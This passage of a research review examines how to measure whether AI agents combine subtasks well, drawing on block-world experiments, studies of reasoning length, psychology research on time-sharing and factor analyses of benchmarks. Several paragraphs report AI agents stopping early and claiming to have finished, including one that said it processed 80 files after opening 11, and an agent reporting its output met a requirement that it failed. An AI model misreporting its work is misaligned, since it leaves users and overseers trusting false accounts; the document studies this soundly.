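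In the block world, a fairly simple experiment could separate the two explanations. Evaluators could give the model the height estimates it produced in the separate tests and have it complete the Combined Task with them. If it then did as well as the simulation predicts, the shortfall came from measuring too little. Evaluators could also require a fixed number of measurements per block without supplying the estimates. A model that only lacked the inclination to measure should then do as well as predicted, while one that couldn't coordinate measuring with planning should still fall short.

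Whatever causes the shortfall, the method can only detect effort that a model makes on the subtasks but not on the full task. Everitt and colleagues assume that small subtasks require less goal-directedness than large tasks. But a model that measured every block only once in both settings would estimate poorly, so its predicted performance would be low and it could get a perfect goal-directedness score.

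### Newer models

Nobody appears to have published a rerun of the block tests on newer models. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses the closest method. The researchers had OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b move through grids of walls and open squares, and compared its moves with the shortest route rather than with a prediction from subtasks. They warn that consistent failure may come from limited capability. The agent moved less efficiently on larger and more crowded grids. In a small grid where it had to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal, it succeeded in all 100 runs. When the researchers removed the door, 75% of its remaining wrong moves went towards the key, which it no longer needed. An agent can therefore fall short of its best performance because something distracts it, even if it isn't reluctant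 to work.

In *Reasoning Shift*, Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026) provide better evidence on the central finding, that models put less work into a problem when it is part of something larger. They gave five reasoning models 400 olympiad-level mathematics problems in several ways. One condition put two unrelated problems in each prompt, and another put a long passage of Shakespeare before a single problem. The table gives the share of problems solved, with the change in reasoning tokens per problem in brackets.

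| Model | One problem alone | Two problems together | One problem after Shakespeare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 74.5% | 62.4% (−30%) | 67.8% (−43%) |
| Gemma 4 31B | 72.7% | 52.8% (−39%) | 67.0% (−32%) |
| gpt-oss-120b | 73.8% | 64.0% (−28%) | 64.0% (−51%) |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 82.8% | 67.0% (−41%) | 80.3% (−14%) |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 74.8% | 65.0% (−34%) | 70.8% (−21%) |

The middle column resembles the drop in measurements. Every model wrote less for each problem when it had two to solve, and solved fewer of them. As in the block world, the models mostly cut back on checking. For Qwen3-32B, a long irrelevant passage shortened the reasoning before the first candidate answer by 12% and the reasoning after it by 36%.

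The last column is hard to explain as reluctance towards a larger task or difficulty combining parts, because there is no larger task and nothing to combine. The passage shortened the models' reasoning even though they recognised it as irrelevant. Any text before a problem may have this effect. If so, it would affect every full research run, because the agent works on later steps after a long record of earlier ones. It could have contributed to the simpler solutions that agents built in the full neuroscience pipeline.

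Asking for maximum effort barely helped here either. It made gpt-oss-120b write about 14% more both with and without the Shakespeare passage, so its reasoning was still 51% shorter with the passage. Its accuracy with the passage fell slightly, from 64.0% to 61.8%.

Shorter reasoning accounts for only part of the lost accuracy. The researchers had Gemma 4 recheck reasoning it had produced after the irrelevant passage. Accuracy rose from 67.0% to 68.3% with the passage still in place and to 71.8% with it removed, close to the 72.7% for a problem alone, so rechecking was evidently less effective with the passage present. They also trained a small model, Olmo 3 7B, to keep reasoning at length despite irrelevant text. After a long unrelated conversation, the trained model wrote 9% less than usual, compared with 40% less before training. Its accuracy on an easier set of problems still fell from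 96.1% to 89.8%, about as much as before training. Less reasoning also doesn't always reduce accuracy. On a set of graduate-level science questions, Gemini 3 Flash wrote 39% less per question when it had two to answer and did equally well.

Reports from people who use agents also suggest that models withhold effort on large jobs, although these reports are not measurements. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes models that stop early and claim to have finished, mostly on larger or more difficult tasks and on work that software can't easily check. Nolan (2026), in *Advanced AI models are showing signs of laziness*, relays computer scientist Stuart Russell's account of a user who asked Claude Code to go through 80 files. Claude Code reported that it had done all 80 but had opened only 11. Two of the experts Nolan interviewed blame training that rewards short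 answers or low computing costs. Everitt and colleagues similarly raise the possibility that developers trained models to limit output length, which would conflict with careful measuring. If so, a model that measures each block once might be pursuing two goals, and the score reflects only one of them.

Using the highest effort setting in both the component tests and the full run may not remove the problem. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026) found that higher settings change how an agent works as well as how long it works. Agents on higher settings looked up existing fixes more often and spent more time verifying their own output, but neither change reliably improved the results. On one task, GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest setting reported that its output met a numerical requirement, but the output failed the grader's check, while a run at a low setting passed.

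## How psychologists tested for a separate ability to combine tasks

Psychologists looked for an ability to combine tasks in people long before anyone tested AI agents. People who do two tasks at once usually do at least one of them worse than when they do it alone, and some people's performance drops much more than others'. Many researchers suspected that this reflected a separate skill, which they called time-sharing ability. It differs from integration in a research project because the tasks run at the same time and neither needs the other's result. But the reasoning is similar, because researchers measured people on each task alone and on both together, then asked whether a separate ability accounted for the differences that the single-task scores didn't explain.

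Much of the interest came from aviation. Jennings and Chiles (1976) report in *An Investigation of Time-Sharing Ability as a Factor in Complex Performance* that instructors at the US Federal Aviation Administration thought some trainee air traffic controllers failed because they couldn't do several tasks at once, even though they had each of the necessary skills. In one study of flight training, scores on two tasks performed together distinguished promising trainees from weak ones, while scores on the same tasks performed separately did not.

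The psychologist E. A. Fleishman had also found that, as people practised a complex task, their performance came to depend on something that his simpler tests did not measure. He suggested, among other things, that people differ in a separate ability to integrate their other abilities. Jennings and Chiles add the plainer explanation that the simpler tests left out something the complex task required.

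*Time-sharing ability at different levels of practice* (Jerneić, 2007) sets two conditions for a general ability to combine tasks. Performance on combined tasks must be relatively independent of performance on the same tasks alone, and people who do well with one combination must also do well with others.

### Sixty students and four tasks

Sverko (1977), in *Individual Differences in Time-Sharing Performance*, tested both conditions with 60 women studying at the University of Illinois. They had four tasks:

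- keep a stylus on a target that moved round on a revolving disk
- press the numbered button that matched a digit on a display
- count backwards in threes
- press the left or right foot pedal depending on the pitch of a tone

Each student did every task alone and in all six possible pairs, with three one-minute trials of each. Sverko asked the students to pay equal attention to both tasks in a pair. The table gives the average results.

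| Task | Alone | With pursuit | With digits | With counting | With tones |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pursuit, share of time on target | 44% | – | 17% | 42% | 41% |
| Digits, correct presses per minute | 66.8 | 34.2 | – | 28.9 | 56.1 |
| Counting, correct counts per minute | 37.1 | 33.6 | 22.5 | – | 27.8 |
| Tones, reaction time in milliseconds | 468 | 565 | 764 | 855 | – |

Every combination reduced performance, in some cases by more than half, so a time-sharing ability had plenty of opportunity to show itself.

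Sverko then ran a factor analysis, which looks for a few unobserved factors that could explain the correlations among many measures. His 16 measures covered each of the four tasks alone and paired with each of the other three. A time-sharing factor would have linked the paired measures across different tasks but not the solo ones. He found four factors instead, one for each task, which together accounted for 79% of the variation. The counting factor, for example, was about as closely related to counting alone (a loading of 0.94, where 1 is the usual maximum) as to counting in the three pairs (0.90 to 0.96). A fifth factor would have added only 4%.

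The digit task fitted this pattern less well, especially when students also had to count. Sverko suspects that under so much pressure, some students favoured one task over the other despite the instructions. This would raise one score and lower the other without any difference in ability.

The four factors also correlated with each other, at 0.31 to 0.51, so students who were good at one task tended to be good at the rest. This is not evidence of time-sharing, because the solo scores also correlated with each other, at 0.42 for the digit task and pursuit.

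### Correlations between the losses

Sverko also calculated each student's losses directly. If S is the score on a task alone and T is the score on the same task in a pair, the loss is

D = (S − T)/S.

He added the two losses in each pair. In the digit and counting pair, the average score fell by 57% for digit presses and 39% for counts, for a total of 96 percentage points.

If time-sharing is a general ability, a student with a large total in one pair should also have a large total in another. But two pairs that share a task will tend to correlate anyway. A student who happened to do unusually well at pursuit alone would seem to lose more in every pair that included pursuit. (The block-building tests had a similar problem, because the same subtask results went into the predictions for several tasks.) Sverko therefore used only the three comparisons without a shared task:

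| Totals compared | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Pursuit with digits, and counting with tones | 0.060 |
| Pursuit with counting, and digits with tones | −0.068 |
| Pursuit with tones, and digits with counting | 0.056 |

He concluded that losses are not consistent across task combinations and that there is no support for a general time-sharing ability. He noted that a 1917 study of 40 schoolchildren had reached the same conclusion about what psychologists then called "the power of distributing attention".

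### Why a difference can be unreliable when both tests are good

Two sets of scores with a lot of measurement error will correlate weakly even if they reflect the same ability. Sverko reports trial-to-trial reliabilities between 0.75 and 0.93 for the original scores, but none for the losses. A difference between two scores is usually less reliable than either score.

When two tests have equal variances and unrelated errors, the reliability of the difference between their scores is

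(average reliability of the two tests − correlation between them) / (1 − correlation between them).

Suppose two tests each have a reliability of 0.8 and correlate at 0.7. The difference between their scores has a reliability of (0.8 − 0.7)/(1 − 0.7), or 0.33.

Subtracting one test score from the other removes most of what they have in common, but the errors don't cancel because they are unrelated. If each test has a variance of 1, of which 0.2 is error, and the two scores correlate at 0.7, the variance of the difference is 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.7, or 0.6. Error accounts for 0.4 of that, so only a third of the variance reflects real differences between people.

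The table shows how the result changes with the correlation when both tests keep a reliability of 0.8.

| Correlation between the tests | Reliability of the difference |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.71 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 |
| 0.7 | 0.33 |
| 0.75 | 0.20 |
| 0.8 | 0 |

A good test of the whole task can therefore still give an unreliable residual. The better the component scores predict the whole-task score, the less real variation remains after the prediction is subtracted, but the measurement error from both tests remains. Improving the component tests to cover more of what the whole task requires will usually make the prediction better and the residual noisier.

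Longer tests make the difference between scores more reliable, but they have to be much longer. If the two tests in the example were nearly five times as long, their reliability would rise to 0.95 and the correlation between them to 0.83. The difference would then have a reliability of 0.70, still lower than that of either original test.

Using regression to predict the whole-task score from the component score works slightly better than subtracting one score from the other. Regression gives the component score a weight of 0.7 in this example, so the residual contains less of that score's error and has a reliability of 0.42. But some of that reliable variation is component skill that the imperfect component test missed, which can create a spurious factor.

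### What this means for the 1977 result

The reliabilities in Sverko's experiment average 0.84, and he reports that the correlations between solo and paired scores on the same task were among the highest in his data. If those correlations were about 0.76, the formula would give the losses a reliability of 0.33. (This is only a rough guide, because his losses are percentages and he added two of them together.)

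With that reliability, two totals would correlate at only 0.33 even if they measured the same ability. If the underlying abilities correlated at 0.5, the totals would correlate at about 0.17. In a sample of 60 people, a correlation near zero has a margin of error of about 0.25, so none of Sverko's three results alone could rule out an underlying correlation of 0.5.

The three correlations are more informative together. They average 0.02, with a margin of error of about 0.15 if they are independent. That is strong evidence against one ability that determines how much people lose in every combination, and just enough to cast doubt on an underlying correlation of 0.5. It is weak evidence about a correlation of 0.3, which would produce an observed correlation of only 0.10. Sverko therefore went too far in calling his results clear evidence, because they do not rule out a modest general ability.

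### A factor for monitoring lights and meters

Jennings and Chiles reached a more favourable conclusion with a different set of tasks. They tested 39 male college students on equipment built by the Civil Aeromedical Institute to measure skills that aircrew need. The students did six tasks one at a time, and also three at a time in two sets. One set combined watching warning lights, mental arithmetic and solving a problem as a team. The other combined watching meters, identifying patterns and tracking a moving dot with a control stick.

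Students' performance got worse mostly on the monitoring tasks when they had other work to do. The average time to respond to a green light rose from 1.4 to 6.5 seconds, and the time to notice a shift on a meter rose from 12.5 to 23.2 seconds. The time per arithmetic problem rose only from 10.1 to 10.9 seconds.

The correlations also changed for the monitoring tasks but much less for the others.

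| Measures compared | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Arithmetic time, alone and combined | 0.83 |
| Tracking error, alone and combined | 0.61 |
| Green-light time, alone and combined | 0.33 |
| Meter time, alone and combined | 0.17 |
| Green-light time and meter time, both alone | −0.06 |
| Green-light time and meter time, both combined with other tasks | 0.61 |

When students monitored lights or meters as their only task, their speed at noticing one did not predict their speed at noticing the other. When they did the monitoring alongside other tasks, the two speeds were correlated, even though the lights and meters belonged to different groups of tasks. A factor analysis of all 22 measures found one shared factor for lights and meters in the combined tests, but separate factors for them in the solo tests. Jennings and Chiles interpret the shared factor as a time-sharing ability.

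They explain its absence from the other tasks by suggesting that students gave priority to the demanding ones. Someone who puts arithmetic first will do about as well at it as usual, and only their scores on the lights and meters will reflect how quickly they can look away and back. This is plausible, but it makes the ability much narrower than the one the instructors described, and no factor covered combined performance in general.

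The solo monitoring tests may also have measured the wrong skill. A student who only has to watch ten lights is always looking at them, so the score mainly reflects reaction speed. In the combined test, the student has to remember to check the lights. A separate test of checking at intervals might have predicted much of the combined score, and the factor would then represent a component skill that the solo tests missed.

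The researchers' own correlation table raises a further difficulty. Students who identified patterns quickly when that was their only task also responded faster to the green lights while doing arithmetic and problem-solving, with a correlation of 0.65. That is about twice the correlation with their speed at the same lights alone. Solo pattern speed also correlated with performance on the red lights (0.47) and meters (0.30) in the combined tests. Jennings and Chiles require a time-sharing ability to be independent of solo performance on the tasks it involves, and they acknowledge that pattern speed has a moderate relation to the new factor. But if a solo test of a different task predicts the factor this well, part of the factor may be general speed.

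The value of 0.65 is probably too high, since it stands out among 231 correlations from only 39 people, a small sample for a factor analysis of 22 measures. Jennings and Chiles ask for a replication before anyone accepts the ability as established.

### What later researchers made of the conflict

Ackerman, Schneider and Wickens (1984), in *Deciding the Existence of a Time-Sharing Ability*, reviewed the methods and examined four earlier studies in detail. They concluded that the data and analyses were generally inadequate to settle whether the ability exists, and that a reanalysis did not rule it out. They also criticised the use of correlations and factor analysis, and discussed how researchers chose and scored tasks and dealt with practice and reliability.

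Practice could easily have affected the losses Sverko measured. Because each round of his experiment tested the four tasks alone before the pairs, a student who was still improving would do better in the pairs and seem to lose less from combining tasks. The measured loss would then partly reflect how quickly the student learned.

Standard factor analysis also makes a general ability hard to find. After extracting factors, researchers usually rotate them to make them easier to interpret, which means recalculating them so that each measure relates strongly to one factor and weakly to the rest. An ability that contributes a little to every combined task doesn't fit that pattern, so rotation tends to divide it among the other factors. Both of the 1970s studies used this kind of rotation, so the lack of a general factor in their results is weaker evidence against a general ability than it looks.

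*Is Time-Sharing a General Ability* offers a way to reconcile the results. The experiment had eight conditions that differed in three characteristics of the demands they made on people, so any two conditions shared two, one or none of these characteristics. People who coped well in one condition also coped well in others with similar demands, but not in those with relatively different demands. The researchers concluded that time-sharing depends on several narrower capacities that are only weakly related.

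On this account, the lights and meters tasks grouped together because both require people to keep checking a display, while Sverko's pairs had little in common. The account also fits the results of *Time-sharing performance of choice-response tasks*, in which 80 truck drivers aged 20 to 61 did four computerised reaction-time tasks alone and in pairs. Solo and combined performance loaded on separate factors, and combined performance declined faster with age. This seems to support a separate ability, and random error in the scores would not produce the age difference. But all four were reaction-time tasks, so the combined scores may reflect a skill that would not extend to very different combinations.

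The strongest modern evidence for a broader ability comes from Redick and colleagues (2016), in *Cognitive Predictors of a Common Multitasking Ability*. They tested 534 young adults on several complex multitasks with considerably different demands and found a common factor in their performance. They also measured working memory (holding information in mind while using it), attention control, and fluid intelligence (the ability to solve unfamiliar problems). These three abilities accounted for a substantial part of the multitasking factor, with working memory and fluid intelligence contributing more than attention control.

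This supports the idea that people who handle one busy task well tend to handle others well. It doesn't show that a separate ability remains after accounting for component skill, because the researchers measured overall performance on each multitask, not how much worse people did than when they did each part alone. Psychologists could also already use other tests to measure much of the ability common to the multitasks.

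### Estimating the final step directly

Susan Embretson developed a different approach, the multicomponent latent trait model, for test questions that require several mental steps. She published it in 1980, under the name Whitely, and extended it in 1984. People answer the whole question and also subtasks that each isolate one component. For example, to complete the analogy "hand is to glove as foot is to ...", a person has to work out the rule that connects the first two words and then choose the answer that follows it. A tester can ask for the rule in one subtask, then supply it in another and ask only for the choice, so that a mistake in finding the rule doesn't affect the choice.

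The model gives each person an ability θ for every component, and gives each question a difficulty b for every component. The chance that the person solves that component is

P = 1/(1 + e^−(θ − b)).

If ability equals difficulty, the chance is 50%. If ability is one unit higher, it is 73%. The chance of solving the whole question is then

P(whole) = a × P₁P₂…Pₙ + g × (1 − P₁P₂…Pₙ).

Here a is the chance of solving the whole question when the person has solved every component, and g is the chance of getting it right, for example by guessing, when they have failed at least one component. When a = 1 and g = 0, this is the product rule.

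Suppose a person finds the rule 80% of the time and makes the right choice 90% of the time, so the product is 0.72. Let a be 0.85, and let g be 0.25 because each question has four possible answers. The person will solve 0.85 × 0.72 + 0.25 × 0.28, or 68%, of the whole questions. Subtracting this from the product gives a shortfall of only 0.04, because lucky guesses offset most of the failures on questions whose components the person solved. The model puts the failure rate on those questions at 15%.

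The model also avoids the error that comes from multiplying averages over easy and hard questions, since it calculates the product separately for each person and each question. And it can use the pattern of answers to individual questions. A researcher who has only two average scores can't tell whether people failed the whole questions after solving the parts or after missing one of them. (The compositionality gap in language models, which counts only questions whose parts a model has solved, corresponds roughly to 1 − a.)

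But a value of a below 1 could also result from an untested component, or from a subtask that gave away information people have to find for themselves in the whole question. The model also uses one value of a for everybody, so it can show that people as a group often fail to finish questions whose parts they can solve, but not that some people are consistently better at finishing. To test for a separate ability, researchers would have to let a vary from person to person and check whether people with high values on one kind of test also had high values on another.

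In practice, the model has been more useful for finding which components people lack. Embretson and Yang's *A Multicomponent Latent Trait Model for Diagnosis* generalises it to broad achievement tests, where different questions require different components, and applies it to a large mathematics test. Their version still assumes that strength in one component cannot make up for weakness in another. It diagnoses both the broad components and the more specific attributes within them, so a teacher could see which part of mathematics a student needs to work on.

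## Whether AI models share a separate integration factor

Testing AI agents for a separate integration ability requires residuals from several unrelated tasks, measured on many models. No published study appears to have factor-analysed such residuals. But researchers have often factor-analysed ordinary benchmark scores, and their results suggest how hard it would be to detect a separate integration ability.

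### What each explanation predicts

Suppose a model's score on a whole task is

score = a × general capability + b × integration + task-specific skill + noise,

where a and b measure how strongly the task depends on each ability. A component test has b = 0, because it involves only one step. If integration is a separate ability, b is above zero for whole tasks in several domains, and models with equal general capability still differ in integration. The three explanations of the shortfall then predict different patterns across models.

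| Explanation | Residual when evaluators repeat all the tests | Residuals from unrelated tasks, after removing general capability | Residual and overall benchmark scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate integration ability | Similar | Correlated | Little relation |
| General capability that the component tests missed | Similar | Uncorrelated | Stronger models have smaller shortfalls |
| Noise | Different | Uncorrelated | No relation |

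A faulty grader or an untested step in one task would produce a residual that repeats on that task but is unrelated to residuals on other tasks.

The evidence from earlier studies is weak and mixed. Models ranked similarly across the block-building tasks, as we would expect if integration were a separate ability. In ChainSWE the ranking changed between setups, and in AgentCoMa weaker models had larger shortfalls, which fits general capability better. None of these studies controlled for general capability before comparing residuals across tasks.

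### How a false factor arises

Evaluators can remove only an imperfect measurement of general capability, and what remains can make residuals correlate even when no integration ability exists.

Let g be general capability, with a variance of 1. Evaluators measure it with one set of component tests, a battery, whose score is B = g + e. If the battery has a reliability of 0.8, g accounts for 80% of the variance of B, so the error e has a variance of 0.25. Two whole tasks depend only on g and on independent noise with a variance of 0.2:

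T₁ = g + u₁ and T₂ = g + u₂.

The evaluators use regression to predict each whole-task score from the battery. The slope is the covariance of T and B divided by the variance of B, which is 1/1.25, or 0.8. The residuals, here observed minus predicted, are

R₁ = T₁ − 0.8B = 0.2g − 0.8e + u₁

R₂ = T₂ − 0.8B = 0.2g − 0.8e + u₂.

Both residuals contain 0.2g − 0.8e, which has a variance of 0.04 + 0.16 = 0.20. Noise raises each residual's variance to 0.40, so the two correlate at 0.20/0.40 = 0.5.

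A model that the battery underrates will do better than predicted on both tasks, and one that it overrates will do worse on both. An evaluator who sees this pattern could easily conclude that some models are better at combining steps.

If each task has its own battery and the errors are independent, the residuals share only 0.2g, so their covariance falls to 0.04 and their correlation to 0.1. The table gives the false correlation for other reliabilities.

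| Reliability of each battery | One battery for both tasks | Separate batteries |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.27 |
| 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.03 |
| 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.01 |

Measuring the whole tasks more precisely makes the problem worse unless the component tests improve too. If evaluators did enough full runs to cut the noise variance from 0.2 to 0.05, the false correlation between residuals when one battery is used would rise from 0.5 to 0.8, because the battery's error would make up more of each residual.

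The horizon residual uses subtraction on a log scale, which fixes the slope at 1. In this example, the residuals would then share only the battery's error, and the false correlation would be 0.56 if they used the same battery and zero if they used separate ones. With separate batteries, it is zero only if whole-task scores rise exactly as fast with general capability as the prediction does. Otherwise, every residual still partly reflects general capability.

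*AGC-Bench* (2026), a creativity benchmark, illustrates how this problem could affect a real analysis. It covers 83 models in six creative domains, and a single factor accounts for 81.5% of the variation in their scores. The factor remained after a statistical control for fluid reasoning, which the paper takes as evidence that creativity is more than general capability. But suppose all six domain scores depended only on general capability, with the same noise and control reliability as in the derivation. After the control, the residuals would still correlate at 0.5, and one factor would account for 58% of their variation. Its eigenvalue (a factor's variance, where 1 equals the variance of one test) would be 3.5, well above the paper's cutoff of 1.53, which is based on random data. The usual significance test therefore cannot detect this problem, because the shared error is a real pattern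 in the scores.

### Removing too much

The opposite mistake is to estimate general capability from the same tasks whose residuals are under study. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, removed the main shared dimension from the scores of 19 models on five benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics, science and coding. Seven of the ten correlations between the remaining scores were negative, with an average of −0.24. He interprets these as signs of specialised abilities that general capability had hidden.

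The average correlation is almost exactly what the arithmetic alone produces. When five tests depend equally on a shared dimension and otherwise vary independently, subtracting their average leaves residuals that correlate at −1/(5 − 1), or −0.25. With only two whole tasks, the correlation would be −1, since a model that scores above its two-task average on one must score below it on the other.

Some of the individual correlations may still be real. MATH, a mathematics benchmark, and GPQA Diamond, a science benchmark, were still correlated at 0.59. When Krakauer removed only the trend over time instead, all ten correlations were positive and averaged 0.71. So the same scores can appear to support either trade-offs between abilities or one strong general ability, depending on what the researcher removes.

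### Separate batteries and joint models

Evaluators can avoid both errors by measuring general capability only with component tests and using a different set of them for each whole task. Matched component tests often differ between tasks already, since the steps of a biology pipeline have little in common with the steps of a software repair. The block-building tests did not use separate sets because they reused subtask results.

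Separate batteries do not help when both leave out the same skill, such as research judgement.

The remaining correlation of 0.1 arises because measurement error lowers the regression slope from 1 to 0.8. A joint latent variable model avoids this by estimating general capability from all the scores at once. The basic reason for using factor analysis this way, given in *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025), is that it separates what tests share from noise specific to each.

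With two batteries and two whole tasks, the central check needs only correlations. If general capability is all they share,

expected correlation between the whole tasks = (correlation of a battery with a whole task)² / (correlation between the batteries).

In the example, a battery and a whole task correlate at 0.816 and the two batteries correlate at 0.8, so the whole tasks should correlate at 0.833, and they do. If half of the noise variance in each whole task were instead a shared integration ability, the whole tasks would correlate at 0.917 and the other correlations would stay the same, so the check would fail.

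Evaluators can't run this check with a single battery, because a one-factor model fits any three such correlations exactly. Given the higher correlation of 0.917, the model would estimate the battery's reliability as 0.73 instead of 0.80. Evaluators couldn't distinguish a real integration ability from a slightly less reliable component test, so they need either a second battery or an independent estimate of the first one's reliability.

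### How many models the test needs

Evaluators can calculate a confidence interval for a correlation r across n models by first converting r to z = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)). They can then calculate the interval for z, which has a standard error of 1/√(n − 3), and convert the limits back to correlations. The table gives the 95% interval for an observed correlation of 0.5.

| Independent models | 95% interval |
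|---|---|
| 8 | −0.3 to 0.9 |
| 18 | 0.0 to 0.8 |
| 30 | 0.2 to 0.7 |
| 100 | 0.3 to 0.6 |

The block-building study tested eight models, which is too few to distinguish a strong shared ability from none. Ruling out a correlation of zero isn't enough either, because a false factor also produces a positive correlation. In the example with separate batteries, the residuals correlate at 0.35 if half of the noise variance is integration ability and at 0.10 if none of it is. An evaluator would need about 115 independent models for an 80% chance of detecting that difference.

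Models from one developer are not independent, because they often share training data and methods. Suppose a study covers 40 models, five from each of eight developers, and half of the variation in each residual comes from the developer. When the true correlation is near zero, these models give about as much information as 20 independent ones. Versions of one model with different reasoning settings add even less information per model.

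The scaffold brings in more variation. Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, estimated how much of an agent's coding ability comes from its model and how much from its scaffold. On a log-odds scale, their equation is

log-odds of success = model ability + scaffold ability − task difficulty.

The prediction method has no term for a particular model working unusually well in a particular scaffold. It was tested on left-out combinations whose model and scaffold had each been used by other agents. The score was how often a success received a higher predicted probability than a failure. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues, the method scored 93.0%. Predictions from each task's average success rate alone scored 85.2%, and a version fitted to all the results, including the left-out ones, scored 94.9%.

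This suggests that evaluators can correct for a change of scaffold reasonably well by adding a constant, but the correction is too rough for measuring integration. Across 30 combinations that Ge and colleagues held out, the predicted ability was wrong by an average of 0.79 on the log-odds scale. If an agent completes a task half the time, an error of that size could raise the prediction to 69%, which would create a spurious horizon residual of 0.32. Ge and colleagues also warn that model and scaffold may stop being independent as developers train more models with specialised scaffolds.

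The ability scores cannot show whether integration is a separate factor, because they all come from complete coding tasks. Each model gets a single score that combines its component skills with whatever integration ability those tasks require.

Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents*, provide a useful template for testing a residual. They looked for stable habits in records from 80 models and 50 scaffolds, such as how much an agent plans. For each habit, they first estimated and removed the effects of the task and scaffold. They kept a habit only if it passed three checks:

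- Two random halves of a model's runs on the same task gave similar results.
- Differences between models on one task tended to recur on other tasks, with an average correlation of at least 0.3.
- Differences between models accounted for at least 10% of the variation between runs.

Zhao and colleagues factor-analysed the 79 of 318 measures that passed. The resulting factors describe working style rather than ability, so they are not evidence about integration.

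A residual that fails these checks probably doesn't reflect an ability, but one that passes may not either. With a single battery of component tests, the false correlation of 0.5 exceeds the 0.3 threshold. If evaluators split only the full runs into halves and use the same component scores for both, the error in those scores will affect both residuals, so they have to split or rerun the component tests as well.

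### What factor analyses of benchmarks have found

Most analyses of AI benchmarks find one dominant factor. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), a single factor accounted for 75% of the variation among 156 models on ten widely used benchmarks. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. The correlation was almost as high for benchmarks in different subjects (0.68) as for those in the same subject (0.79).

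Part of this agreement comes from comparing old models with new ones, since later models are better at nearly everything. When *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) removed the improvement expected from model size, the average correlation between benchmarks fell from 0.64 to 0.48. A substantial general factor remains after such corrections, so any study of integration has to remove it first.

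AI benchmark scores don't always reflect one dominant factor. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) analysed 134 models on eight safety benchmarks and found three factors. A single factor explained only 47% of the variation and fitted the data badly. How strictly a model refuses requests was almost unrelated to the factor behind TruthfulQA, a test of avoiding common falsehoods, and Do-Not-Answer, a set of requests a model should decline. Factor analysis can therefore detect separate traits in AI models when the models differ enough in them. It is unknown whether models differ that much in integration.

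The closest thing to an agentic factor comes from Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*. The analysis looks for weighted sums of benchmark scores that capture as much of the variation between models as possible. The largest captured about half of it and had only positive weights, so it works as a measure of general capability. The next one was borderline significant. These are its main weights:

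| Benchmark | What it tests | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| The Agent Company | Office work in a simulated firm | 0.42 |
| OSUniverse | Using a computer | 0.37 |
| OSWorld | Using a computer | 0.35 |
| Factorio Learning Environment | Building factories in a game | 0.33 |
| VideoMME | Understanding video | −0.35 |
| VPCT | Predicting simple physics from images | −0.28 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Research-level mathematics | −0.26 |

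The four agentic benchmarks, in which a model works through a task over many steps, account for more than half of the total squared weight. This is roughly what an integration ability would look like. The method requires each new dimension to be unrelated to the previous ones, and since the general dimension has only positive weights, the next must have some negative ones. The negative weights therefore do not show that agentic skill comes at the expense of vision or mathematics.

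The five highest-scoring models on this dimension were all Anthropic's Claude models, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI, which is why Epoch AI calls it "Claudiness". The dimension may mostly reflect a difference between the two companies' training priorities. Epoch AI also had to estimate many missing scores from those of similar models, and a borderline result could depend on how it estimated them.

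Even if the dimension is real, models could score highly on it because they are good at operating a computer, which is a component skill. Epoch AI did not test the separate steps of these tasks, so nobody can calculate how well the models should have done on the full tasks.

Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* compares models' scores in one field, such as mathematics or software, with their general scores. A model with a mathematics score of 160 and a general score of 155 does better at mathematics than at other things. The difference between a similar score for long agentic tasks and the general score would not measure integration, because it would include every skill that agentic tasks need more than other benchmarks do. The software and mathematics benchmarks also count toward the general score, so the comparison subtracts part of a model's field score from itself.

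### Residuals after removing release date

*One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) is the study closest to a factor analysis of residuals. It removes a general trend from benchmark scores and tests whether agentic and professional tasks still group together. The data cover 96 combinations of model and reasoning setting, each scored on 12 benchmarks. Four of these benchmarks, which Zhu calls economic, test paid professional work or multi-step tool use: GDPval, Terminal-Bench and two τ-Bench customer service tests.

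Zhu subtracted the score expected from each model's release date and factor-analysed the remainder. Using the rule he had chosen in advance, he found only one factor, so the economic benchmarks did not have their own. When he extracted three factors anyway, all four economic benchmarks loaded on the same one, at 0.50 to 1.01, while the other eight averaged 0.32. He treats this pattern as exploratory, because no rule supported three factors and the three were closely related.

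The failure to find a separate factor is weak evidence that none exists. Before the date adjustment, the main dimension accounted for 79% of the variation in scores. If that share is similar for every benchmark, each has 21% left. If the four economic benchmarks shared all of it, the extra factor would have an eigenvalue of only 4 × 0.21 = 0.84. To pass the test, a second factor needed an eigenvalue above 1.57, the value produced by random data. The test could therefore have missed a strong agentic ability. The date adjustment leaves slightly more variation for a second factor to explain, but Zhu acknowledges that the sample is small for this test.

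He also tried to predict each economic benchmark from the other 11. A single average of the other scores explained 77% of the variation, and three factors explained 81%. This improvement is small but probably real for the linear methods, which predicted best. With methods based on decision trees, the single average did better. The three factors also improved predictions for the other eight benchmarks, by slightly more on average. They therefore capture something that general capability misses, but it isn't specific to agentic work.

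Zhu calculated these residuals by subtracting the score predicted by a model's release date, not the score predicted by its component scores. A model with a high residual on Terminal-Bench could therefore have better coding skills, better integration or both. Adding matched component tests to a dataset of this size would make it possible to tell which.

### When general scores fail to predict agent scores

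*APTBench* (Qin, Xi and colleagues, 2025) found that several models' scores on standard tests of knowledge, coding and mathematics correlated only weakly with their performance as agents on SWE-bench Verified, a software benchmark. Six models scored between 86 and 88 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, but differed by as much as 30 points on SWE-bench Verified. These results might seem to favour a separate integration ability.

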